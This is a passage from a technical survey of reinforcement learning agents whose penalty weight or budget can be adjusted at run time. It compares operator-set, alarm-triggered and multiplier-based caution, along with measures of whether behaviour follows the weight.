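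Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, go furthest in this direction. Their agent collects all its data while following a single nominal reward, the one the designer mainly cares about. During learning, half of each batch keeps that reward, while for the other half the algorithm recomputes the reward with altered coefficients and gives the network a matching input. This adds negligible computation, because recomputing a reward takes only simple arithmetic.

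Each altered coefficient is between a quarter and four times its nominal value. The code printed in the paper scales the coefficients of each alternative either all down or all up. For a linear reward, the ratio of penalty to task reward, which λ measures, therefore stays within a factor of four of its nominal value.

The method improved performance on the nominal reward itself across 23 simulated control tasks. Training on the altered rewards without the matching input lowered performance by up to 40%. Results were best when 30% to 50% of the updates used altered rewards.

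Nauman and colleagues tested adjustment after training on three simulated bodies. They set 13 target speeds for a running cheetah and nine standing heights for a hopper. For a walking humanoid, they multiplied the coefficient on a penalty for forceful actions by nine values from 1/16 to 16, which is the closest of the three tests to adjusting λ. Changing the input changed behaviour in the intended direction, and results were comparable to those of an agent that had collected data under every reward.

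However, the agent had trained on every reward in these tests, and it looked up each one in a table of learned codes with one entry per reward. The table had entries for penalty multipliers of 1 and 2 but not 1.5, so the tests did not measure how the agent would behave at a weight it had not trained on.

Switching to a very different reward worked less well. When the agent switched between the rewards for eight humanoid tasks, such as walking, crawling and clearing hurdles, without further training, it reached about 40% of optimal performance on the best pairs of tasks. Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may struggle to learn behaviour that its nominal policy rarely produces.

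Choosing the nominal weight for an adjustable penalty therefore involves a trade-off. A cautious nominal agent seldom goes near the vase, so when the operator lowers λ, its network has little data about what happens there. A bold agent collects that data by breaking vases, which may be acceptable in simulation but not in a real house.

### Ways to feed in the weight

The simplest design is concatenation, which appends w to the list of numbers describing the state. If the network's first layer receives both, it computes

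W_s s + W_w w + b,

where W_s, W_w and b are learned parameters. At this stage, changing w adds the same amount to each unit whatever the state, and later layers must learn how caution should depend on the situation. O'Callaghan and Mannion append the weights after two image-processing layers, so four weights sit beside thousands of image features. A concatenated network accepts any weight, including ones that training never sampled. A table of learned codes accepts only the weights it has entries for.

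Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, lets the weight act on the network's internal features more directly. Perez, Strub and colleagues introduced it in *FiLM* (2018) for answering questions about images. A small side network turns the conditioning input, here w, into a scale γ(w) and a shift β(w) for each feature h, which becomes

γ(w)h + β(w).

(This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.) If h is large whenever a vase is close, a high penalty weight can amplify it, and a weight of zero can switch it off. The image-editing version of ParetoSlider uses a similar design, adjusting scales and shifts in 19 blocks of a pretrained model. The adjustments start close to zero, so the model initially behaves almost as it did before.

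A hypernetwork gives the weight the most influence, because it takes w as input and outputs the parameters of a second network, which chooses the actions. *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2020) used this design for several objectives, outside reinforcement learning. In principle, each weight can have its own policy, while the hypernetwork shares what it learns across weights. The drawback is the number of outputs the hypernetwork needs. AMOR's policy has four layers of 1,024 units, so a hypernetwork that generated all of it would have to output more than three million numbers.

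PCHC instead uses five expert networks, placed at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the scale between two objectives. A fixed formula based on the beta distribution, a family of smooth curves between 0 and 1, turns the operator's weights into a share for each expert, and the policy blends the experts' outputs in those proportions. This formula covered a larger region of outcomes than a learned rule for setting the shares, by about 3% when the robot got up from a fall and about 40% when it walked. The formula makes the shares change smoothly with the weights, but the robot's behaviour can still change abruptly, because a small difference in joint movements can decide whether it falls.

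### Comparison with specialist policies

A conditioned network has to learn many behaviours with one set of parameters, so it might be worse at each than a specialist policy. Alegre and colleagues found that, at equal weights, ordinary PPO trained for those weights alone learned faster than AMOR and still had a higher total reward when training stopped. They suspect that longer training would narrow the gap. In PCHC's tests, policies trained for fixed weights performed about as well as the conditioned one.

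Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, found that conditioning could even help. Their agents learned from fixed logs of past behaviour, with α setting the trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the recorded actions. With their own method, one policy conditioned on α did about as well as a separate policy for each α after the same number of learning steps. On a simulated running task, the conditioned policy's best score was 841, against 733 for the best separate policy. On a humanoid running task, it was slightly lower, at 614 against 638. They suggest that conditioning may act as a regulariser, discouraging the network from fitting quirks of the data.

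The same approach did not work well with a linear combination of the two objectives. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest this may be because α controls scale as well as preference. In their version of the linear method, α also sets a multiplier inside an exponential, (1 − α)/α, which falls from 19 at α = 0.05 to about 0.05 at α = 0.95. Their own method avoids this scale effect by computing an improved policy for each objective separately and training the final policy to imitate a weighted mixture of them.

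### Results on humanoid robots

AMOR balances seven rewards. Six concern how closely the character follows the recorded motion, and the seventh penalises jerky or forceful movement. Training took about five days per character on one graphics card, with 8,192 simulations running in parallel.

Alegre and colleagues then tried 8,192 random weight vectors on each of three motions (standing idle, walking and dancing). No result dominated another for the same motion, so the settings produce trade-offs, but a better policy might still beat them all. They also ran 32,768 episodes at each of three smoothness weights, and the character moved more smoothly as the weight rose.

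On the real robot, raising the smoothness weight reduced the jitter in a dance. For a double pirouette, the team had to change the weights during the motion. A high weight on matching velocity helped the robot build up enough spin, and a higher smoothness weight near the end helped it come out of the turn. Finding these settings took about a day of trials on the robot, while each retraining took five days.

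PCHC has more detailed measurements at intermediate weights. The researchers trained one policy to get up from a fall and another to walk, and tested each at five settings in 1,000 parallel simulations. In both tasks, one objective was to withstand pushes. The other was to save energy when getting up, or to take long strides when walking.

| Weight on withstanding pushes | Energy used (J) | Still standing after strong pushes | Stride (m) | Deviation from path (m) |
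|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 463 | 62% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 481 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 518 | 76% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 583 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 666 | 97% | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Every measure moves in the intended direction, but unevenly. Almost half of the improvement in staying upright comes between weights of 0.5 and 0.75, and more than half of the reduction in path deviation comes between 0 and 0.25. The paper describes these transitions as smooth, but five points are too few to tell a steep slope from a jump. The five experts are positioned at these same weights, so there are no measurements between them. For the physical robot, the paper describes behaviour only at the two extreme settings.

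Huang and colleagues ran a finer sweep, training a simulated humanoid to walk with a fixed weight on following a direction and adjustable weights on energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They raised each adjustable weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 evenly spaced settings while the other four shared the remainder. They repeated this for different ways of combining the objectives, with three training runs of 1.2 billion steps for each.

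Merging the rewards before estimating any values made the robot more responsive to the weights than combining advantages, the method used in AMOR and PCHC. On average, an objective's score rose by 0.45 per unit of its weight with merged rewards, compared with 0.23 with combined advantages. But changing one weight also disturbed the other objectives more, by 0.29 per unit compared with 0.11. In a second simulator, the two methods were almost equally responsive (0.51 and 0.49), but combining advantages still disturbed the other objectives less. Whether it is better to weight the rewards or the advantages therefore seems to depend on the setup.

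The energy and smoothness objectives are the most similar to a penalty on the robot's behaviour. Huang and colleagues checked how often the higher of two weights also gave the higher score, which would happen about half the time by chance. In the first simulator, it happened for 79% of pairs on energy and 89% on smoothness with merged rewards, but for 66% and 53% with combined advantages. Because 53% is close to chance, raising the smoothness weight of the network trained with combined advantages would not reliably make the robot move more smoothly.

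The measure of responsiveness also cannot distinguish gradual change from sudden change. It averages the slopes between neighbouring settings, and because the settings are evenly spaced, the intermediate scores cancel out. The result is the score at 0.95 minus the score at 0.05, divided by 0.9, so two robots with the same scores at those two settings receive the same value.

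## Three ways to set caution at run time

If a network takes the penalty weight as an input, someone or something must choose the weight while the agent runs. An operator can set it by hand, an alarm can raise it when danger is near, or a running tally of past violations can raise or lower it. Researchers have built a system of each kind.

### An operator: LION

Factories often have long logs from an existing controller but cannot let a half-trained agent experiment on the machinery. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on such logs alone. The main danger is that the new policy may choose actions that the logs barely cover, for which the predicted rewards can be badly wrong. Most methods therefore penalise departures from the old controller's behaviour, and the developer has to fix the size of the penalty before testing the policy on the real system.

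Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the operator set the policy's caution after deployment. Their system, LION, trains one policy for the whole range between copying the old controller and freely pursuing predicted reward. They call the setting λ, but unlike a penalty weight, it lowers caution as it rises, with 0 the most cautious value and 1 the least. If f, for freedom, stands for LION's setting, the penalty weight is (1 − f)/f, which is 19 at f = 0.05, 1 at f = 0.5 and 0 at f = 1.

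LION first trains one network to imitate the old controller and several others to predict how the system responds to actions. It then trains the policy on simulated runs inside these predictions. Each run starts from a logged state with a random f, which the policy receives beside the state at every step. Training minimises

L = −Σ γᵗ [f e(sₜ, aₜ) − (1 − f) p(aₜ)],

where the sum covers all steps of all runs, e is the predicted reward and p is the squared distance between the policy's action and the imitation network's action. The prediction networks often disagree about the reward, and LION uses the lowest of their estimates. It also rescales the rewards so that they have about the same magnitude as the distances.

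At f = 0, the most cautious setting, only the distance counts, so the policy should copy the old controller. But the simulated runs visit states that never appeared in the logs, and Swazinna and colleagues found that the policy could drift away from the recorded behaviour there. To counter this, they added a second penalty, on the squared difference between the old controller's logged actions and the policy's actions at f = 0.

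LION draws f from the distribution Beta(0.1, 0.1), which favors values near 0 and 1. About three quarters of the draws fall within 0.05 of 0 or 1, compared with a tenth under uniform sampling, and only about a fifth fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Swazinna and colleagues found that the extremes needed this emphasis and that interpolating between them seemed easier. The policy therefore trains least on the intermediate settings, although an operator looking for a compromise will mostly use those.

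The main test used 16 datasets from the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with problems common in industrial control, such as delayed effects and hidden variables. The policy adjusts three controls and receives only six of the 20 state variables, so its input covers the last 30 time steps. Its reward combines two conflicting goals, low fatigue and low consumption. Each dataset holds 100,000 interactions, collected by a bad, mediocre or optimised controller that took between 0% and 100% of its actions at random.

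Swazinna and colleagues evaluated each policy at many closely spaced values of f from 0 to 1. The distance from the old controller's behaviour rose steadily with f on every dataset, as the theory predicts for an exactly optimal agent. Performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell. At its best setting, LION matched or beat the best earlier method on 13 of the 16 datasets and came close on the other three.

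The peak is consistent with the result that lowering the penalty weight never reduces the best policy's return. That result concerns the return that training maximises, which for LION is the predicted return. As f rises, the policy moves into situations where the predictions are less reliable, and its real return can fall while its predicted return keeps rising.

Swazinna and colleagues suggest finding the peak by starting at f = 0, raising f in small constant steps, and stopping as soon as performance drops below the best so far or below the old controller's. The operator then goes back to the last good setting. They compared the result on three datasets with two other methods, MOPO and RvS. MOPO penalises uncertainty in its predictions, and they trained a separate MOPO policy for each penalty size. RvS trains a single policy that takes a requested return as input. The returns are negative,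 so values closer to zero are better.

| Dataset (old controller, share of random actions) | LION: final f | LION: return | MOPO: final penalty | MOPO: return | RvS: final request | RvS: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, 40% | 1.0 | −102.4 | 2.4 | −107.2 | −287 | −158.2 |
| Mediocre, 0% | 0.2 | −70.8 | 2.4 | −87.8 | −81 | −86.6 |
| Optimised, 60% | 0.35 | −58.9 | 2.5 | −72.4 | −71 | −61.9 |

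The steps were 0.05 for LION and 0.1 for MOPO, which started at 2.5. With MOPO, the operator never got further than one step because the next policy always did worse. With LION, the search lasted four steps on the mediocre dataset, seven on the optimised one and all 20 on the bad one.

Swazinna and colleagues attribute this to how the policies are trained. Policies trained separately with MOPO often behaved very differently even when their penalties were close. LION trains all its settings in one network, which pushes neighbouring settings towards similar behaviour. This is plausible, but MOPO also differs from LION in its penalty and its use of a value function, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a network. Comparing LION with a library of separately trained LION policies would have been a cleaner test.

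The stopping rule works when too much freedom lowers measured performance, and does so gradually enough that one step past the peak does little harm. It would fail for the box-moving robot with a vase in its way, because that robot's task return keeps rising as the operator lowers the penalty weight, even when the robot starts to go through the vase. The operator would never see a drop in performance as a signal to stop, so avoiding side effects requires monitoring them directly.

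Swazinna and colleagues also mention possible difficulties "when interpolating between vastly different behaviors", though they observed none in their experiments. All 16 datasets come from one benchmark with continuous controls, and a task that requires choosing between two distinct routes would be a harder case. The researchers also warn that imitation may fail if the log comes from several operators with different habits, which would undermine the safe starting point at f = 0.

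### An alarm: the mood-conditioned agent

An operator who moves a setting in small steps is too slow if danger can appear within seconds. Fumarola and Ruan, in *Mood Manifolds*, describe an agent whose caution can change in the middle of an episode when an alarm goes off. Its policy takes three numbers as input, which together they call a mood: a reward gain, a hazard-cost gain and a temperature. For a given mood, training maximises

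reward gain × reward − cost gain × cost + temperature × entropy,

where entropy measures how random the agent's actions are. The cost gain divided by the reward gain is the penalty weight λ.

The work does not seem to have appeared in a journal or conference proceedings. The International Conference on Machine Learning hosts the paper with *Knobs of the Mind*, by Ruan, Fumarola and Torres, listed as an Amazon expo demonstration. *Mood Swings*, a web page about an earlier version, lists only a presentation at the 2025 conference.

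In the earlier version, Fumarola and Ruan trained 36 moods separately, but the network never received a mood's three numbers as input. Changing those numbers after training therefore could not have changed its behaviour, although they wrote that an agent could switch moods this way. That version labels its plots of an agent switching moods "illustrative". The later version feeds the mood to the policy and uses a network without that input as a baseline.

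Fumarola and Ruan tested the new agent in two simulated worlds. In Pac-Mind++, it collects pellets in a 20 × 20 maze with four ghosts, and touching an active ghost ends the episode. In MiniHack-HazardRooms, it searches for an amulet in rooms with lava, spikes and monsters. They trained it 12 times in each world, drawing a new mood for every episode. Six moods gave these results in Pac-Mind++:

| Mood | Reward gain | Cost gain | Temperature | λ | Return | Collisions |
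|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 167 | 5.8% |
| Exploratory | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 148 | 3.1% |
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 141 | 2.4% |
| High reward, high caution | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 158 | 1.6% |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 132 | 0.9% |
| Low reward, high caution | 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 6 | 96 | 0.4% |

Collisions fall as λ rises, but λ alone does not determine the result. Two of the moods have λ = 1, and the one with larger gains earns more reward and has fewer collisions. This may be because larger gains make the bonus for random actions matter less. The neutral mood is a poor choice because another setting of the same network earns more reward with fewer collisions.

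The mood enters the network through FiLM layers, which scale and shift its internal features. Separate value estimates for reward and cost stop the two from competing for one prediction. The loss also contains a term with two parts. One part penalises large changes in the action probabilities when the mood changes slightly:

KL(π_m ‖ π_(m+ν)) / ‖ν‖²,

where KL measures how different two probability distributions are, and ν is a small random change to the mood m. The other part rewards the network, up to a limit, for acting differently in different moods, so that it cannot satisfy the first part by ignoring the mood.

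In simpler versions, some networks ignored the mood. When Fumarola and Ruan only appended the mood to the observation, three of 12 training runs produced networks that behaved almost identically in every mood. This happened in one of 12 runs with FiLM layers and in none with the full version. The last two results differ by a single run, so most of the evidence favours FiLM over appending the mood.

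They then measured the agent's results at 96 moods other than the named ones and compared them with estimates interpolated between neighbouring moods on a grid. The average normalised error was 0.049, compared with 0.108 when the mood was only an extra part of the observation. On average, then, the agent's results change almost linearly between grid points, though the error could still be large at a few moods. Training had sampled moods across the whole range, so the test included none beyond the training range.

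A single network also changed its behaviour less abruptly than a library of policies did. Fumarola and Ruan trained 64 specialist policies on a grid of moods and always used the one nearest to the requested mood. Where the nearest specialist changed, the action probabilities jumped by 0.41 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour. The single network's corresponding jump was 0.08. Part of the gap may come from arbitrary differences between separately trained policies, and part from the smoothness term, which directly penalises such jumps.

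The alarm goes off when the network's estimate of future cost rises far enough above its usual level. A controller then moves the mood from (2, 0.25, 0.2) to (1, 2, 0.4) over ten steps, which raises λ from 0.125 to 2. In Pac-Mind++, this switch more than doubled the agent's typical distance from the closest active ghost (a median of 5.8 cells, up from 2.4) and cut the chance of a collision after the alarm from 6.1% to 1.7%. In MiniHack-HazardRooms, it reduced deaths from lava and monsters after the alarm from 8.4% to 2.3%, but also reduced the reward collected after the alarm by 9.6%.

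These are large improvements for a small loss of reward, but they depend on the alarm going off in time. The agent learned to estimate costs in the same worlds where Fumarola and Ruan tested it, and a hazard it had never met might not raise the estimate at all. The ten-step transition could also be too slow if a ghost is only two or three cells away. The cost estimate also takes the mood into account, so it may fall once the agent becomes cautious, which could end the alarm while the ghost is still close. Fumarola and Ruan suggest hysteresis as a possible safeguard, where the agent would leave the cautious mood at a lower level of danger than the level at which it enters.

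At very high cost gains, the agent can become so cautious that it freezes, because it expects high costs in most places it could go. It then avoids collisions but stops collecting reward, much like an agent trained on a penalty alone. Fumarola and Ruan do not report the gain at which freezing starts. They recommend measuring return and cost over a grid of moods before deployment, ruling out the regions where cost rises faster than the monitor can react, and limiting how far the mood may move in one step.

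### A running tally: multipliers that remember

The third way to set the weight needs neither a person nor a prediction of danger. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues start with a limit on the average penalty and let λ respond to how well the agent has kept to it. Their method divides time into periods. After each one, it updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average penalty − limit)),

where η is a step size. λ rises after a period in which the agent exceeded the limit and falls after one in which it stayed below. They state the rule for rewards that must reach a minimum, where λ rises after a shortfall, but it works in the same way.

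Many training algorithms already adjust λ this way while the policy is learning. This method keeps adjusting λ after training, as an input to a weight-conditioned policy that stays fixed.

The weight's movement matters, for example, when the vase robot's average impact is limited to 5. The route through the vase (impact 8) and the detour (impact 2) tie at λ = 0.5, so no fixed weight determines how the robot should mix them.

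Now suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.02, and λ is updated after every run. The robot goes through the vase, exceeds the limit by 3, and λ rises by 0.06. This happens nine times, until λ reaches 0.54. The robot then takes the detour, stays 3 below the limit, and λ drops to 0.48. From then on it alternates between the two plans. Its average impact approaches 5 and its average return approaches 8.5, the same as if it chose between the plans by flipping a fair coin. This is the highest average return it can get within the limit.

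In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored regions, R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in a central region, R₀. From R₀ it must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. If the agent chooses between the available moves with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each region, which meets both requirements.

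Each monitored region has its own weight, λ₁ or λ₂, and being in R₀ is worth 1. If both weights are below 1, the agent maximises its score by being in R₀ every other step. This leaves at most half of the time for the two monitored regions together, but they need two thirds. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in that region forever and neglects the other. If both weights equal 1, every region is worth the same, so every policy gets the same score, whether right or wrong. No fixed pair of weights leads the agent to the right policy, but changing the weights over time can send it to each region in turn.

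The weights can do this because they record how far the agent has fallen behind in each region, which its location does not show. Until a weight hits its lower limit of zero, it is proportional to the region's deficit since the start. When the deficit is large enough, the network switches to a policy that reduces it. The lower limit prevents the agent from building up unlimited credit in good periods and using it to neglect a region later.

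Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure satisfies the requirements over the long run with probability 1, and that the average main reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far any single reward can be from its required level. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by some margin, that the network responds optimally to each λ, and that the rewards in each period are an unbiased sample of what the current policy earns. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of policies, so it no longer applies if someone stops updating λ and keeps the current policy.

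In the simulation of the three-region problem, the probability of staying in R₁ jumped from 0 to 1 when λ₁ passed 1. The method works here because of this jump. The agent never spent a third of any single period in R₁, but it averaged a third overall.

They compared this with a common algorithm that updates the policy's parameters and λ together. With that algorithm, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 periods, but the behaviour did not change until about 390,000 because the policy had to relearn its response. A weight-conditioned policy has already learned the response, so it can switch at once. In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

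The method suits requirements for which a good period can make up for a bad one, such as monitoring time or energy use. It is much less suitable for protecting a vase. The robot in the example breaks nine vases before it first takes the detour and then breaks one in every two runs, while staying within a limit on its long-run average. Starting with a high λ would prevent the first nine breakages but not the later ones.

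### Choosing a weight or a budget

A penalty weight sets how much return the agent should give up to avoid one unit of penalty. An operator who sets one does not know in advance how much harm the agent will do. The operator can instead set a budget, which limits how much penalty the agent may incur, but then does not know how much return the agent will give up to stay within it.

A limit on average impact is closely related to a penalty weight. As the vase robot's impact budget rises from 0 to 2, its best average return rises by 3.5 per unit, because it can take the detour in more of its runs. From 2 to 8, the return rises by only 0.5 per unit, as the robot goes through the vase more often. These two rates are the robot's breakpoints in λ. A weight between them, such as 1, leads to an impact of exactly 2, because each further unit of impact would add only 0.5 to the return but 1 to the penalty.

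A budget on average impact can therefore produce intermediate averages that adjusting a weight skips. Raising λ from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts the robot's impact from 8 to 2. Lowering the budget from 5.1 to 4.9 only reduces the share of runs in which the robot breaks the vase from about 52% to 48%. The average impact changes gradually, but each run still ends with the vase either broken or whole.

A budget can instead limit the impact of every single run. The robot must stand still if the limit is below 2. It can take the detour at 2 or above, squeeze past the vase at 5 or above, and go through the vase at 8 or above. No penalty weight selects the plan of squeezing past the vase. The transitions between plans are still abrupt, but the impact never exceeds the operator's limit.

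In practice, a fixed weight often misses a limit. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark where agents navigate hazardous 3D worlds by sight, an agent trained with a fixed penalty weight balanced reward against cost, with no guarantee of staying below the cost limit. Adjusting the weight during training kept costs close to the limit, but they fluctuated around it, and rewards were often the lowest of all the methods. A more elaborate feedback rule for adjusting the weight met the limits consistently.

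A large enough penalty weight can work as well as a hard constraint. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares the two for heating and cooling buildings. On hidden test buildings, a planner that treated comfort as a hard constraint scored 0.01185, and one that penalised discomfort with a weight of 10,000 scored 0.01184, where lower is better. A weight this large works when the requirement is achievable and should nearly always take priority, but it gives an operator little room to adjust the trade-off.

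### Policies conditioned on a budget

A network can also take a budget as input instead of a weight. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the policy the remaining budget at each step, which in the experiments is the starting budget minus all safety costs so far. If the remaining budget falls below zero, the agent receives a large fixed penalty at every step. The policy can therefore take more risk early on and become careful as the budget runs out.

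They argue that the remaining budget is a clearer sign of risk than the multiplier used by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. The budget also applies to every run. On a double pendulum, agents trained to respect an average limit were safe from some starting positions and unsafe from others, a difference hidden by the average. Agents that received their remaining budget as an input did best overall. Agents trained with the same penalty for overspending but without this input left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task.

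Sootla and colleagues also tested changing the budget after training. A policy trained only on a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, but exceeded the limit in some runs. A policy trained on random budgets between 5 and 100, a range well beyond both test budgets, kept to the limits better. On harder navigation tasks with a fixed budget, a few runs still broke the limit.

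Training on every budget can be expensive, so Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect data at only a few thresholds and estimate the rest. They write the value of an action as

Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a) · z(ε),

where ε is the cost threshold, ψ describes the state and action, and z describes how values depend on the threshold. The same ψ serves every threshold, so the network only has to interpolate z. For each threshold the method then computes a multiplier λ and favours actions with a high reward value minus λ times their cost value. The operator sets a budget, and the algorithm converts it into a penalty weight.

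Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the error in these values at thresholds between the training ones, and the bound shrinks with more training thresholds. The proof assumes that z is close to a polynomial in ε, with random errors. A polynomial changes gradually and can only approximate a sharp corner, such as the one in the vase robot's best return at a budget of 2. The bound is therefore most useful where behaviour changes smoothly with the budget.

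The Constrained Decision Transformer learns from offline data. Given the return and the cost that the operator wants for the rest of the episode, it predicts the action that usually led to such a result in the logs. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the network learns to match the requested cost, although the operator means it as an upper limit. If a task needs a cost of only 5 and the operator allows 20, matching the request would add unnecessary cost.

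The other weakness appears when a request is rare in the data. Bai and colleagues derive a bound on how far the result can be from the request. The bound grows with 1/α + 2, where α is the smallest probability that the logged behaviour produces the requested return and cost. If α falls from one in 10 to one in 1,000, the bound becomes more than 80 times as large. An operator who asks for a high return at a very low cost may be requesting a combination that rarely appears in the logs. Their method, RCDT, adds a cost penalty with an automatically adjusted weight and gives more influence to logged episodes with good trade-offs between return and cost.

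A network given a budget may therefore exceed it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compares three budget-conditioned methods on a simulated robot that had to press buttons while avoiding hazards. The Constrained Decision Transformer reached a reward of 0.53 at a cost of 1.68, and CCAC reached a reward of 0.68 at a cost of 4.31. The deterministic version of the paper's own method had a lower cost, 0.97, but a reward of only 0.16. Costs varied widely between runs for both CCAC and the paper's method.

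A policy that meets its budget on average can still take unsafe individual actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter for such actions. At each step, the filter limits the cost of the next action based on the remaining budget, remaining time and context, and changes any proposed action that exceeds the limit. This protects against a single high-cost action as long as the system can predict each action's cost.

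### Conditioning on confidence

Caution can also concern what the agent does not know. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a value function that takes a number δ between 0 and 1 as input. Its output Q(s, a, δ) is the highest value q for which

Pr[Q\*(s, a) ≥ q] ≥ 1 − δ,

where Q\* is the true value of the action under the best policy. At δ = 0.01, the true value should be at least as high as the estimate with 99% probability. At δ = 0.5, the probability need only be 50%, so the estimate can be higher. A smaller δ therefore makes the agent more cautious.

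One version of the method subtracts from each action's estimated value an amount proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state. Suppose the constant is 1, a familiar action with 100 examples has an estimated value of 5, and a rare one with four examples has an estimated value of 5.5. At δ = 0.01, their cautious values are about 4.79 and 4.43, so the agent chooses the familiar action. At δ = 0.5, they are about 4.92 and 5.08, so it chooses the rare one. The choice switches abruptly at δ ≈ 0.21, as it does at a breakpoint in λ.

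The update for one δ can also use estimates from smaller values of δ, because a bound that holds with at least 99% probability also holds with at least 50% probability. The network keeps the highest valid bound, much as the envelope update uses good policies from other weights.

After training, the agent can adjust δ itself. It checks how well the values at each δ agree with the rewards and states it observes, and gives more weight to the levels that fit best. If its estimates prove too pessimistic, it becomes less cautious during the episode. Hong and colleagues report better results than earlier offline methods with a fixed level of caution, including on Atari games. But the agent judges its caution by how well it predicts reward, so if breaking a vase does not affect the reward, doing so will not make the agent more careful.

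## Whether behaviour follows the weight

A network can take a penalty weight as input without changing its behaviour in response, as happened in some training runs of the mood-conditioned agent. Its behaviour can also change in the wrong direction. De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changing the weights changes behaviour in the intended way. An agent is controllable if its returns depend on the weights in a regular way and different weights produce measurably different returns.

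Whether an agent's behaviour follows the weight is separate from the quality of its Pareto front. The front is a set of outcomes and doesn't show which weight produced each one. An agent can therefore have an excellent front even if adjusting the weight is useless for controlling its behaviour.

### What the standard measures miss

Hypervolume, the most common measure, is the size of the region between the agent's outcomes and a deliberately poor reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. The vase robot has three plans: going through the vase (return 10, impact 8), taking the detour (return 7, impact 2) and standing still (return 0, impact 0). If the reference point has a return of −1 and an impact of 10, the three plans cover an area of 72. The detour alone covers 64, so a robot that takes the detour at every weight gets 89% of the full score. If the reference impact were 20, it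 would get 79%.

Expected utility is the average scalarised value over many weights. Some researchers count the best outcome in the agent's whole set at each weight, which assumes that the agent always picks the right one. Others count the outcome that the agent actually produced at that weight. The difference matters if someone wires the control backwards, so that the robot behaves at a penalty share of 0.2 as it should at 0.8. Averaging over all penalty shares from 0 to 1 gives these scores:

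| Robot | Hypervolume | Expected utility (best in set) | Expected utility (as produced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan at every weight | 72 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Always the detour | 64 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Control wired backwards | 72 | 3.22 | −0.33 |

Only the last column shows that the control is backwards. Even in that column, the robot that ignores its weight does fairly well, because the detour is a reasonable compromise.

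Cosine similarity, which *PD-MORL* uses in training, measures how closely the direction of the returns matches that of the weights, with 1 meaning the same direction. Researchers usually rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 first, which gives the detour returns of (0.7, 0.75). A robot that ignores the weights and always takes the detour still has an average similarity of 0.80 across three settings: all the weight on the task, equal weights, and all the weight on the penalty.

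Cosine similarity also doesn't distinguish an agent that is too bold from one that is too cautious. At equal weights, rescaled returns of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both score 0.86. The best policy's returns also need not point in the same direction as the weights. At λ = 0.47, the vase robot's best plan is still to go through the vase, but the detour has the higher cosine similarity, 0.93 against 0.91. *PD-MORL* handles this mismatch by first fitting a function that maps the weights onto the directions of solutions the agent can reach.

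*Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports much better controllability than earlier methods on tasks with up to six objectives. De las Heras Molins and colleagues note that this work, too, relied on cosine similarity.

They recommend rank correlation instead. For each objective, the evaluator ranks the tested settings by that objective's weight, ranks them again by the return it earned, and compares the two orders. Without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

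ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of settings and d is the difference between a setting's two ranks. A value of 1 means that more weight always brought more return, −1 means that it always brought less, and values near 0 mean no consistent order.

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ordering score. It raises each objective's weight from 0 to 1 in steps, rescales the correlation so that 0.5 means no order, and averages the result over objectives. Its agents allocate a city's resources among competing demands. On three problems with 100 demands, the paper compares a plain network with two networks designed for graphs. On one problem, the best graph network reached a hypervolume of 33.7 million, compared with 7.9 million for the plain network, but its ordering score was 0.54 compared with 0.82. It found far better outcomes, but its weights had almost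 no consistent effect on which ones it produced. On the other two problems, hypervolume also rose and the ordering score also fell, but less sharply.

### Three games and 30 weight vectors

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested the measures on Tetris, a version of Snake with 256 snakes, and a simplified MOBA, a battle game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They split each game's reward into three objectives and compared three methods:

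- PPO, trained on the ordinary merged reward.
- Multi-objective PPO without the weights as an input. Training used changing weights, but the network never received them.
- Multi-objective PPO with the weights as an input.

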